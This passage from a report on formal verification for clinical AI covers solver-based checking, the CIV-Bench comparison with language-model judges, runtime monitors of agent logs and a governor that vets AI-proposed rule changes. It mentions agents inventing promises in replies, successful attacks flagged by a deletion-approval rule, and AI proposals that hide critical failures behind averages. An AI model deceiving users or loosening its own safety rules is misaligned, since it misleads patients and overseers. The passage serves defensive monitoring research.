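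The ward monitor in *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards* is designed to work with such time limits. It receives data from wearable sensors, a pill dispenser and a robot, and evaluates rules from the patient's care plan without a solver. When a rule fails, it can alert staff or lock the dispenser. It also calculates how far a value is from its limit, to help staff see which alarms are most serious. For example, a systolic blood pressure of 152 with an upper limit of 140 gives a result of −12.

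The paper illustrates the monitor with an invented day. The patient should take one tablet at 07:00 and one at 21:00, and their blood pressure should fall one to three hours after each. At 21:02, the dispenser opens a third time. The monitor can report this immediately because the daily limit is two tablets. The paper's discussion also treats the missing fall in blood pressure as a violation at 21:02, but this is premature because the pressure could still fall until the three hours end at 00:02. Nobody has yet tested the design with real patients or devices.

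Blocking can still help with a deadline if the hospital turns part of the future duty into a precondition. For example, the agent could be allowed to order the painkiller only after a named nurse has accepted the task of reassessing the patient. This is a "before" rule in the style of Agent-C, which the software can enforce. It prevents the agent from starting a treatment that nobody has agreed to monitor, though it does not guarantee that the nurse will come. The hospital would need an exception for nights when no nurse is free to accept, or the rule could leave a patient in severe pain.

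## How solver verification compares with tests, language-model judges and physicians

Developers can also check clinical rules with tests, physician review or, more recently, a language model. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?*, released in June 2026 with the benchmark CIV-Bench, appears to be the only study that compares all three with a solver on the same rules.

### The benchmark and its results

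Each of the 832 items in CIV-Bench pairs a small synthetic rule set with a safety property that it should satisfy. In 612 items, the rule set violates the property. Of these violations, 528 come from eight areas of care, such as triage, drug safety and unmet social needs, and some develop only over several visits. The other 84 belong to a deliberately difficult "stress tier". One kind of stress item hides a single override of a contraindication among many irrelevant rules.

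The researchers determined the correct answers without a solver by checking every input or reachable state. For each violation, they also ran the rules on a concrete input or event sequence and confirmed that the property failed.

They then compared four automated methods:

- **Solver.** Z3 searched for a violation. For longitudinal items, the verifier combined a bounded search with a time-limited attempt at k-induction.
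- **Random tests.** A program tried 1,000 random inputs or event sequences per item and reported "holds" if none broke the property.
- **GPT-5.5 as a judge.** The model, the strongest available at the time, read the rule set and the property once and gave a verdict, with an example for any violation. Neutral names for the rules prevented it from guessing the answer from the labels.
- **Qwen3-8B as a judge.** This small open model did the same task on a local computer.

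| Method | Violations found (of 612) | False alarms (of 220) | Wrong verdicts | Mean time per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 612 | 0 | 0 | 3 ms |
| GPT-5.5 | 612 | 0 | 0 | 5.9 s |
| Qwen3-8B | 602 | 11 | 17 | 30.2 s |
| 1,000 random tests | 569 | 0 | 43 | 4 ms |

The researchers preregistered the hypothesis that the solver would find more violations than the other methods. The solver found more than random tests did, but GPT-5.5 matched it on every item and gave a valid example for every violation.

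Qwen3-8B's wrong verdicts, 11 false alarms and six violations that it labelled safe, were all in the stress tier. It missed ten violations in total, so it presumably gave no usable verdict on the other four. The random tests raised no false alarms, because a test that breaks the property proves a violation. But they reported 43 faulty rule sets as safe, 27 of them longitudinal.

Three physicians, from internal, emergency and hospital medicine, independently reviewed 30 of the items, of which 20 contained a violation. By majority vote, they found 16 violations and raised one false alarm. On the same items, the solver and GPT-5.5 each found all 20 violations, and the random tests found 18. The physicians often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.22, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

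With only 20 violations, the 95% confidence interval for the physicians' detection rate runs from about 58 to 92 per cent, so the gap between 16 and 18 detections may be due to chance. The task also made poor use of the physicians' expertise. They had to work out which rule overrides which, which is a logic exercise, and were not asked whether the safety properties were clinically right.

### Why random tests miss deep faults

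The benchmark grades violations by depth, which for most items is the number of conditions or visits that must combine to cause the fault. The physicians found everything up to depth three, but only one of four violations at depth six. The random tests found everything up to depth four, 56.5 per cent at depth six and 35.7 per cent at depth 12. (They also found everything at depth eight, which the researchers attribute to a different mix of items.)

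The follow-up tracker shows why depth matters. Suppose that its faulty clean-up closes a need after 11 routine visits. Only one sequence of 12 events exposes the fault, in which a clinician documents a need and 11 routine visits follow. If each test picks every event at random from "document", "resolve" and "routine", with equal chances, the probability of that sequence is 1 in 3¹², or 1 in 531,441. The probability that at least one of 1,000 tests finds it is

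1 − (1 − 1/531,441)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.19 per cent.

The same calculation for shorter waiting periods shows how quickly random testing loses its power:

| Events needed | Possible sequences | Chance that 1,000 tests find the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 243 | 98% |
| 6 | 729 | 75% |
| 8 | 6,561 | 14% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1.7% |
| 12 | 531,441 | 0.19% |

A solver finds the 12-event fault with 12 copies of the transition relation, and its answer does not depend on luck.

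However, these odds assume a rather poor tester. Patients have far more routine visits than other events, and a tester who knows this could generate routine visits 90 per cent of the time and each of the other events 5 per cent of the time. Each test would then have a probability of 0.05 × 0.9¹¹, or about 1.6 per cent, of finding the fault, and 1,000 tests would almost certainly find it. But such tests would rarely find a fault that requires several unusual events.

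The limit of 1,000 tests is also arbitrary. Those tests took 4 ms, so about 1.5 million could run in the 5.9 seconds that GPT-5.5 needed. Even with equally likely events, that many tests would find the 12-event fault about 94 per cent of the time. But each additional event triples the number of sequences, and at 20 events there are 3.5 billion.

### A clean test run and a proof

If 1,000 random tests find no violation, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than three in 1,000 such sequences break the rule. If a proportion p of sequences broke it, the probability of 1,000 clean tests would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds 0.3 per cent. This bound is correct for the tracker, which breaks the rule in about 0.0002 per cent of sequences, but in those sequences it still drops the patient's need.

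The bound also applies only to sequences chosen in the same way as the tests. A patient whose housing problem nobody can solve may well have 11 routine visits in a row, so the fault could affect many real patients. A proof does not depend on how common each sequence is.

The Waymark researchers conclude that the solver's advantage lies in the kind of evidence it provides and not in how many violations it detects. This depends on the verdict:

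| Verdict | Solver | Language-model judge | Random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Violated" | An example to replay | An example to replay | An example to replay |
| "Holds" | A proof for everything within the query | A judgment, backed by the model's past accuracy | No violation in the sample |

All three methods provide the same kind of evidence for a violation. An example from GPT-5.5 that breaks the rule on replay is as strong as one from Z3. The conclusion is therefore right only about "holds" verdicts. GPT-5.5 was correct on all 220 items where the property held, but that does not prove that its next "holds" verdict is correct.

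Trust in the verifier is arguably also partly statistical. The verifier and GPT-5.5 both scored 612 out of 612, which gives each a confidence interval of 99.4 to 100 per cent, and an earlier version of the verifier reported a timeout as "holds". However, other people can check a solver's work by examining a certificate or running a second solver, and a corrected bug stays corrected. A language-model judge's explanation may help a reviewer, but it is rarely complete enough to check mechanically.

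The conclusion about evidence follows from how the methods work, whatever the scores, so the benchmark did not really test it.

### How much the perfect score is worth

The solver's perfect score is less impressive because the items were small enough to solve without a solver. The tracker with the 11-visit clean-up has more than half a million sequences of 12 events but only 13 reachable states, which a simple program can list. A solver becomes necessary when there are too many states to list, as with ten social needs tracked at once, or when doses can take any real value. A benchmark of such rules would need another source of correct answers, such as planted violations.

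The solver never abstained, so a hospital can't use the result to estimate how many undecided rules its engineers would have to handle. The published tables also don't separate longitudinal rules that k-induction proved from those that only passed a bounded search.

All 832 rule sets are synthetic, and the researchers did not check any deployed system. The three published guidelines are closer to practice, but the researchers encoded them themselves. Programs generated the benchmark items, so many are probably variations on the same pattern. The confidence intervals assume the items are independent and may therefore be too narrow. The language-model judges read a clean statement of the rules instead of a conversation, so their task was easier than that of the safety filters sold for chatbots, which the researchers did not run.

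The 3 ms per item does not include writing the rules in logic. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), which covers 38 studies, finds that automatic translations into logic are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning, so a proof based on them can give false assurance. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), a study of how language models formalise the entry criteria of clinical trials, warns that a formalisation can pass verification and still misclassify patients. CIV-Bench gave both the solver and the judges already formalised rules, so its comparison does not test this step.

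Waymark, which employs the authors, has an interest in the subject. Clinical Trials Finder lists the company as the site of a trial of ANCHOR, a verification layer for clinical AI with a library of 3,206 rules. Sanjay Basu, who wrote the study's software, also leads a trial of a system that checks AI-written care plans, according to UCSF's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of CITE (Clinical Inference Tethered to Evidence)*. However, the researchers reported that GPT-5.5 did as well as their verifier, and they published the benchmark and code. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication. Testing stronger models on the same items would reveal little, because GPT-5.5 already made no errors.

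### Comparisons on logs of AI agents

Language-model judges have done worse when they had to follow events over a long log. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) checked logs of AI agents in three simulated environments against rules such as "deliver package 3 before package 2". They compared language models that judged the whole log with models that only identified the facts at each step, while a temporal-logic monitor worked out whether the agent had broken a rule. Even small models with the monitor did better than the largest models judging alone. Giving the judges the correct facts at every step did not reliably help, so their difficulty lay in reasoning about time.

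In a second experiment, Alamdari and colleagues varied the distance between two related events from 1 to 1,000 steps. For a simple rule, smaller models began to fail when the events were about ten steps apart, while the strongest models stayed accurate. For a complex rule, the strongest models also got worse as the distance grew. Increasing the number of rules from 1 to 20 had a similar effect.

These results probably make current judges look weaker than they are, because the models tested on the agents' logs, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are older than GPT-5.5. The first experiment also favoured the monitor, since the researchers determined the right answers by running the same monitor with perfect facts. Even so, GPT-5.5's perfect score covers only depths up to 12, and a patient's record may contain hundreds of entries between a documented need and the point when the software drops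 it.

A judge can also outperform fixed rules. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted 300 faults of six types in the logs of a simulated customer-service agent and added 100 logs without faults:

| Method | Faults found | False alarms on 100 clean logs |
|---|---|---|
| Eight fixed rules | 66.7% | 0 |
| Medium-sized model, told to check each step | 85.7% | 0 |
| Same model, shown only the request and final reply | 61.3% | 33 |
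| Small model, told to check each step | 99.0% | 100 |

The fixed rules found every fault of four types but none of the other two types, which no rule covered. In one of those two, the agent looked up the order twice and never read the refund policy, and the medium-sized model found all 50 of these faults. In the other, the agent added an invented promise to its reply, and the same model found only nine of 50.

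A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. The small model in the last row found almost every fault because it flagged nearly everything, including all the clean logs. Even with zero false alarms in 100 logs, the true rate could be as high as 3.6 per cent. Mohammadi calculates that at that rate, if 5 per cent of an agent's runs were faulty, nearly half of the alarms could be false.

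Formal methods can also raise many false alarms if the records are incomplete. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five general temporal rules to recorded runs of AI agents. One rule requires an approval before any deletion. The monitor flagged 70.1 per cent of successful attacks, but also 29.3 per cent of harmless runs (36 of 123).

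The logic itself worked correctly. On another collection of runs, two other monitors gave exactly the same results. But the records rarely included approvals and never included times, so the monitor could not distinguish an approved action from an unapproved one. CIV-Bench had no such gaps, which helps explain why its solver raised no false alarms. Clinical records often have gaps, such as a lactate test without a collection time.

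### When a test or a judge is the better tool

Tests are better at finding faults that the formal model leaves out, because they run the actual software. For example, a test that placed an order in the VA's record and checked whether it arrived could have exposed the hidden queue, even if no model included it.

A formal model can also help to choose the tests. *Model-guided Fuzzing of Distributed Systems* (2024) describes a tool for testing software that keeps data consistent across several computers. The tool favours tests that reach new states of the model and runs them on the real software. It found 12 new bugs in two systems. In *Six Years Later*, Beyer and Lemberger (2024) compared model checkers with test generators on ordinary programs from two software competitions. The test generators now find more bugs, but almost all of them use formal methods internally.

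Ordinary tests may be enough when faults depend on only a few variables. NIST, the US standards agency, found in a 2001 study that failures in medical-device software involved only one to four interacting variables, according to its *Our Research Program*. Later studies of thousands of failure reports found no more than six in nearly all cases. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore recommends testing every combination of values for a few variables at a time, which is more systematic than random testing.

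This is reassuring for rules about a single visit, but less so for temporal rules. The tracker's fault involves only the status of the need and the number of routine visits, but reaching it takes 12 events. Failure reports also cannot include faults that nobody has noticed.

A language-model judge is the better choice when nobody can write the rule as a formula, for example when checking whether a message to a patient is misleading. It can also point out a hazard that no rule covers. If a team has not yet formalised its rules, a judge can review the English text in seconds, and the team can replay any violation the judge finds.

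For a "holds" verdict, asking the language model for an invariant and having a solver check it makes more sense than asking the model for an opinion. Su and colleagues obtained their processor proofs this way. Most of the time went into the language model's reasoning, and the verification tools took 17 to 39 per cent of the total in the runs they list.

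## Keeping a proof valid as rules, models and guidelines change

A proof covers one version of the rule, the software and the data they use. Song points out that most changes in an AI agent's behaviour come from outside the team that maintains it. For example, a supplier can withdraw a model version, a policy owner can revise a rule, or another department can restructure a database, all without a change to the agent's code. A hospital that repeats its proofs only after code changes would miss these changes.

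### What each change affects

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A guideline changes a threshold | The match between the formal rule and the guideline | Update the rule and the software separately, then rerun the query |
| A new model replaces the old one | Proofs that encode the model or a stand-in for it | Those proofs, and tests of the model's accuracy |
| The software gains a new type of event | Every proof about the transition system | The induction step for the new event, and all bounded searches |
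| A data feed changes | The match between the inputs and the patient | Tests of units, ranges and time stamps |
| The care pathway gets longer | Results of bounded searches | A search up to the new length, or k-induction |

A changed threshold is easy to overlook because the old proof still succeeds. For example, if a guideline lowers the systolic limit for urgent treatment in pregnancy from 160 to 155, but the software and the formal rule both still use 160, the solver finds no violation. Updating the formal rule first helps because the solver then returns a patient whom the old software leaves untreated, such as one with a pressure of 157/100.

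Another query can check the updated software for side effects. It contains both the old and the new decision logic:

```
(assert (distinct (treat-old systolic diastolic)
                  (treat-new systolic diastolic)))
(assert (not (and (<= 155 systolic) (< systolic 160))))
(check-sat)
```

The solver looks for a patient whose treatment has changed even though their systolic pressure is outside the range from 155 to 159. "Unsat" means no such patient exists. If the update had repeated the earlier mistake of writing "and" instead of "or" between the two limits, this query would expose it.

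Adding an event to the software can break a rule that held before. The redesigned follow-up tracker marks a resolved need as "confirmed" and closes it at the next routine visit. Suppose a new event merges two records of the same patient and sets each variable to true if it was true in either record. One record has a need that is still owed, and the other has an earlier need that is resolved but still open. After the merge, "open", "owed" and "confirmed" are all true, so the next routine visit closes a need that nobody has met.

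One-step induction checks each event separately, so if the merge adds no variables and the other events stay the same, the developer only has to check the merge. A bounded search has to start again because the new event can occur anywhere in a trace.

A proof stays mathematically correct when a data feed changes, but the software may no longer behave safely. Suppose a rule requires a repeat test when lactate exceeds 18 mg/dL, and the laboratory switches to mmol/L. A dangerously high result of 36 mg/dL now arrives as 4, and the software orders no repeat test. A check for implausible values might not catch this, because 4 mg/dL is only slightly below normal. The software needs to check the unit too. Hospitals may not notice such faults quickly. In radiology, most deployed AI systems lack robust performance monitoring, according to Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical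 AI* (2026).

### Which proofs survive a new model

A proof that allows the learned model any output survives retraining, while other proofs need at least some new work:

| System | After retraining |
|---|---|
| GlucOS (insulin) | The limit on extra insulin still applies, whatever the new network proposes |
| Vancomycert (antibiotic doses) | Marabou must check the new network, but the induction over any number of doses stays the same |
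| COOL-MC (sepsis treatment) | The tool must recompute the network's choice for each of the 716 conditions, then the survival probability |
| A language model that extracts facts for fixed rules | The proof about the rules still holds, but the accuracy of the extraction needs new tests |

Even a proof that allows any output covers only the kinds of output the formula describes. If the old model answered "yes" or "no" and the new one can also answer "uncertain", the developer has to add that answer to the formula and run the solver again.

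### Upgrades while patients are in care

A correct new version can inherit bad data from a faulty old one. Suppose the developer repairs the version of the redesigned tracker that failed to reset "confirmed", and proves that it no longer closes unmet needs. The proof assumes that patients start with no recorded need, but the repaired software starts with records that the faulty version wrote. In some of these records, all three variables are already true, so the next routine visit will still close an unmet need.

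The team should therefore check every stored record against the invariant "owed implies not confirmed" before the upgrade, and correct those that fail. The tracker's database does not store "owed", so the team has to work it out from each patient's event log.

Deadlines raise a similar problem. Suppose a high lactate result at 08:00 starts a six-hour deadline, and at 13:00 the hospital shortens the limit to four hours. If the new limit applied to the old result, staff would have missed a 12:00 deadline that did not exist until 13:00. In *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, Lanotte (2026) avoids this by judging each task under the rule version in force when the task began. If a correction is urgent enough to apply to current patients, the hospital can create a new task for them with its own deadline.

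### When an AI system proposes a new rule

Lanotte mainly addresses a harder case, in which an AI component proposes changes to the rule itself. For example, a rule might require that staff respond to at least 90 per cent of low-oxygen alarms within a set time. If staffing or sensors change, the ward may start to violate this rule constantly, and the AI component may suggest a different time limit. A separate program, the governor, decides whether the suggestion takes effect:

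1. The designers specify in advance which alarms and responses every version of the rule must cover, and which limits are permitted. The governor rejects any proposal that violates these constraints.
2. The governor tests the proposal on alarms that occur after it was chosen, while the old rule stays in force.
3. The new rule takes effect only if the evidence shows, with a chosen level of confidence, that the success rate is high enough.

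An average can hide failures in the cases that matter most. Song gives the example of a release that raises an agent's accuracy from 86 to 91 per cent but adds a 4 per cent regression on a compliance rule. For alarms, if w is the share that are critical, then

overall success = w × (success on critical alarms) + (1 − w) × (success on other alarms).

If 1 per cent of alarms are critical and staff miss all of those but respond to every other alarm, the overall success rate is still 99 per cent. When Lanotte simulated this situation, a governor that tested only the overall success rate accepted the proposal in all 200 runs at each critical share of 1, 3 and 5 per cent, and in 167 of 200 runs at 7 per cent.

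The fix is to test the critical alarms separately as well, and to accept a proposal only if it passes both tests. For each group, the governor calculates a cautious estimate of the success rate,

p − √(ln(π²q² / 6δ) / 2q),

where q is the number of completed alarms, p is the share that succeeded and δ is the accepted chance of error. The formula allows the governor to check the result after every alarm without exceeding that chance. With both tests, the governor accepted none of the harmful proposals.

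A case study applied the method to a simulated stream of 30,000 low-oxygen alarms. The old rule required a documented intervention between 1 and 3 time units after an alarm, and the proposal extended the window to 8:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Critical share of alarms | 9.9% |
| Overall success under the proposed rule | 95.3% |
| Success on critical alarms | 60.8% |
| Overall test alone | Accepted the proposal after 3,321 alarms |
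| Both tests | Never accepted it |

Before any statistical test, the governor also rejected a second proposal, which would have removed the required intervention. Running both the old and the proposed rule took about three times as long as running the old one alone, but still less than a microsecond per event. The response rates were invented, so the study shows how the method works but not how often real wards would need it.

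The extra test can take a long time. Even if staff respond to every critical alarm, the governor needs 928 critical alarms to establish a 90 per cent success rate at the error level in the paper's example. If one alarm in ten is critical, that takes about 9,280 alarms, or 15 months on a ward with 20 alarms a day. The test can also reject good proposals. In another simulation, the true success rate on critical alarms was 92 per cent, above the required 90, yet the governor accepted none of 100 proposals in the time available.

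Lanotte acknowledges that the result is statistical evidence about past alarms, not a proof about future ones. The result also cannot show that a longer delay is safe for patients. If a ward responds late because it has too few nurses, a longer window makes the late responses count as successes. The only protection against this is the range of limits the designers permitted. For clinical deadlines, having clinicians approve each proposal is probably safer, and any approved change still requires new proofs about the software that must meet the deadline.

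### The record a reviewer needs

A reviewer can judge whether a verdict still applies only if the team has recorded what it depends on. For the redesigned tracker, the record could look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Rule text | R07: "A documented need stays open until someone resolves it" |
| Formal version | owed → open, with the definition of "owed" |
| Software and model | Tracker 4.2. No learned model in the formula |
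| Solver | Name, exact version, settings and time limit |
| Bound or invariant | k-induction with k = 1 and the invariant "owed → not confirmed" |
| Assumptions | No other program can close an entry. Stored records satisfied the invariant at the upgrade |
| Undecided results | R12, on repeat phone calls: solver stopped after 30 seconds. A nurse reviews the call list daily |
| Replayed counterexamples | "Resolve, document, routine" closed an unmet need in 4.1 but not in 4.2 |
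| Sign-off | A clinician for the meaning of the rule and an engineer for the encoding, with dates |

A rule's number should never change. In Song's method, a retired rule keeps its number and its replacement gets a new one, so old tests and logs still refer to the right rule. The build system can also store a digital fingerprint of every file the proof depends on. If a fingerprint changes, the verdict should go back to "undecided" until someone repeats the proof or confirms that the change does not affect it.

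### What regulators ask for

As of late 2026, US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance, EU law and the software standard IEC 62304 do not require a formal proof, and none appears to give special credit for one. Manufacturers can still submit a proof as part of their evidence.

The FDA allows manufacturers to plan changes to AI-enabled devices in advance. Its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that such a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and their impact. Once the FDA has authorised the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make these changes without a new submission for each.

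The previous edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), says that the plan should set acceptance criteria in advance and that a significant departure from the plan probably requires a new submission. A manufacturer could use proofs as one criterion, so that a retrained model enters use only if every safety rule is proved to hold, with none undecided. That edition's examples of suitable changes include retraining on new data and accepting input from new equipment. A new guideline threshold in the rule layer does not clearly fit any of these examples, so the manufacturer should ask the FDA before relying on a plan to cover it.

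FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria that decision-support software must meet to fall outside the definition of a medical device under US law. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes. Another criterion is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation and do not rely primarily on the software, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). A readable rule layer could help to meet this criterion, but a solver's certificate would not, because few clinicians could review it. An agent that places orders by itself would be unlikely to qualify.

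Rules for generative AI are still at an early stage. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a discussion paper that the FDA published in August, with 26 questions, some of them about AI agents. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance.

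In the EU, medical software must already comply with the Medical Device Regulation, which requires verification and validation but does not prescribe a method. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight. It already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that amendments adopted in 2026 moved the deadline for the standalone uses listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027, with a second deadline for high-risk systems in August 2028. The August 2028 deadline probably applies to most AI-based medical devices, because the original Act lists them separately, among products that other EU laws regulate. However, the original Annex III includes systems for emergency patient triage, so manufacturers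 of such systems should check both dates.

IEC 62304, the international standard for the life cycle of medical-device software, is the most relevant standard for repeated proofs. It requires manufacturers to analyse the effects of each change, repeat any verification that the change affects and track versions, but it lets them choose the verification method. If a solver runs inside the product as a runtime check, the standard's rules on third-party components also apply. The manufacturer then has to record the solver's version and, for higher-risk software, review its published list of known faults. For Z3, that review should include the wrong "unsat" answers that Philipp reported in November 2026.
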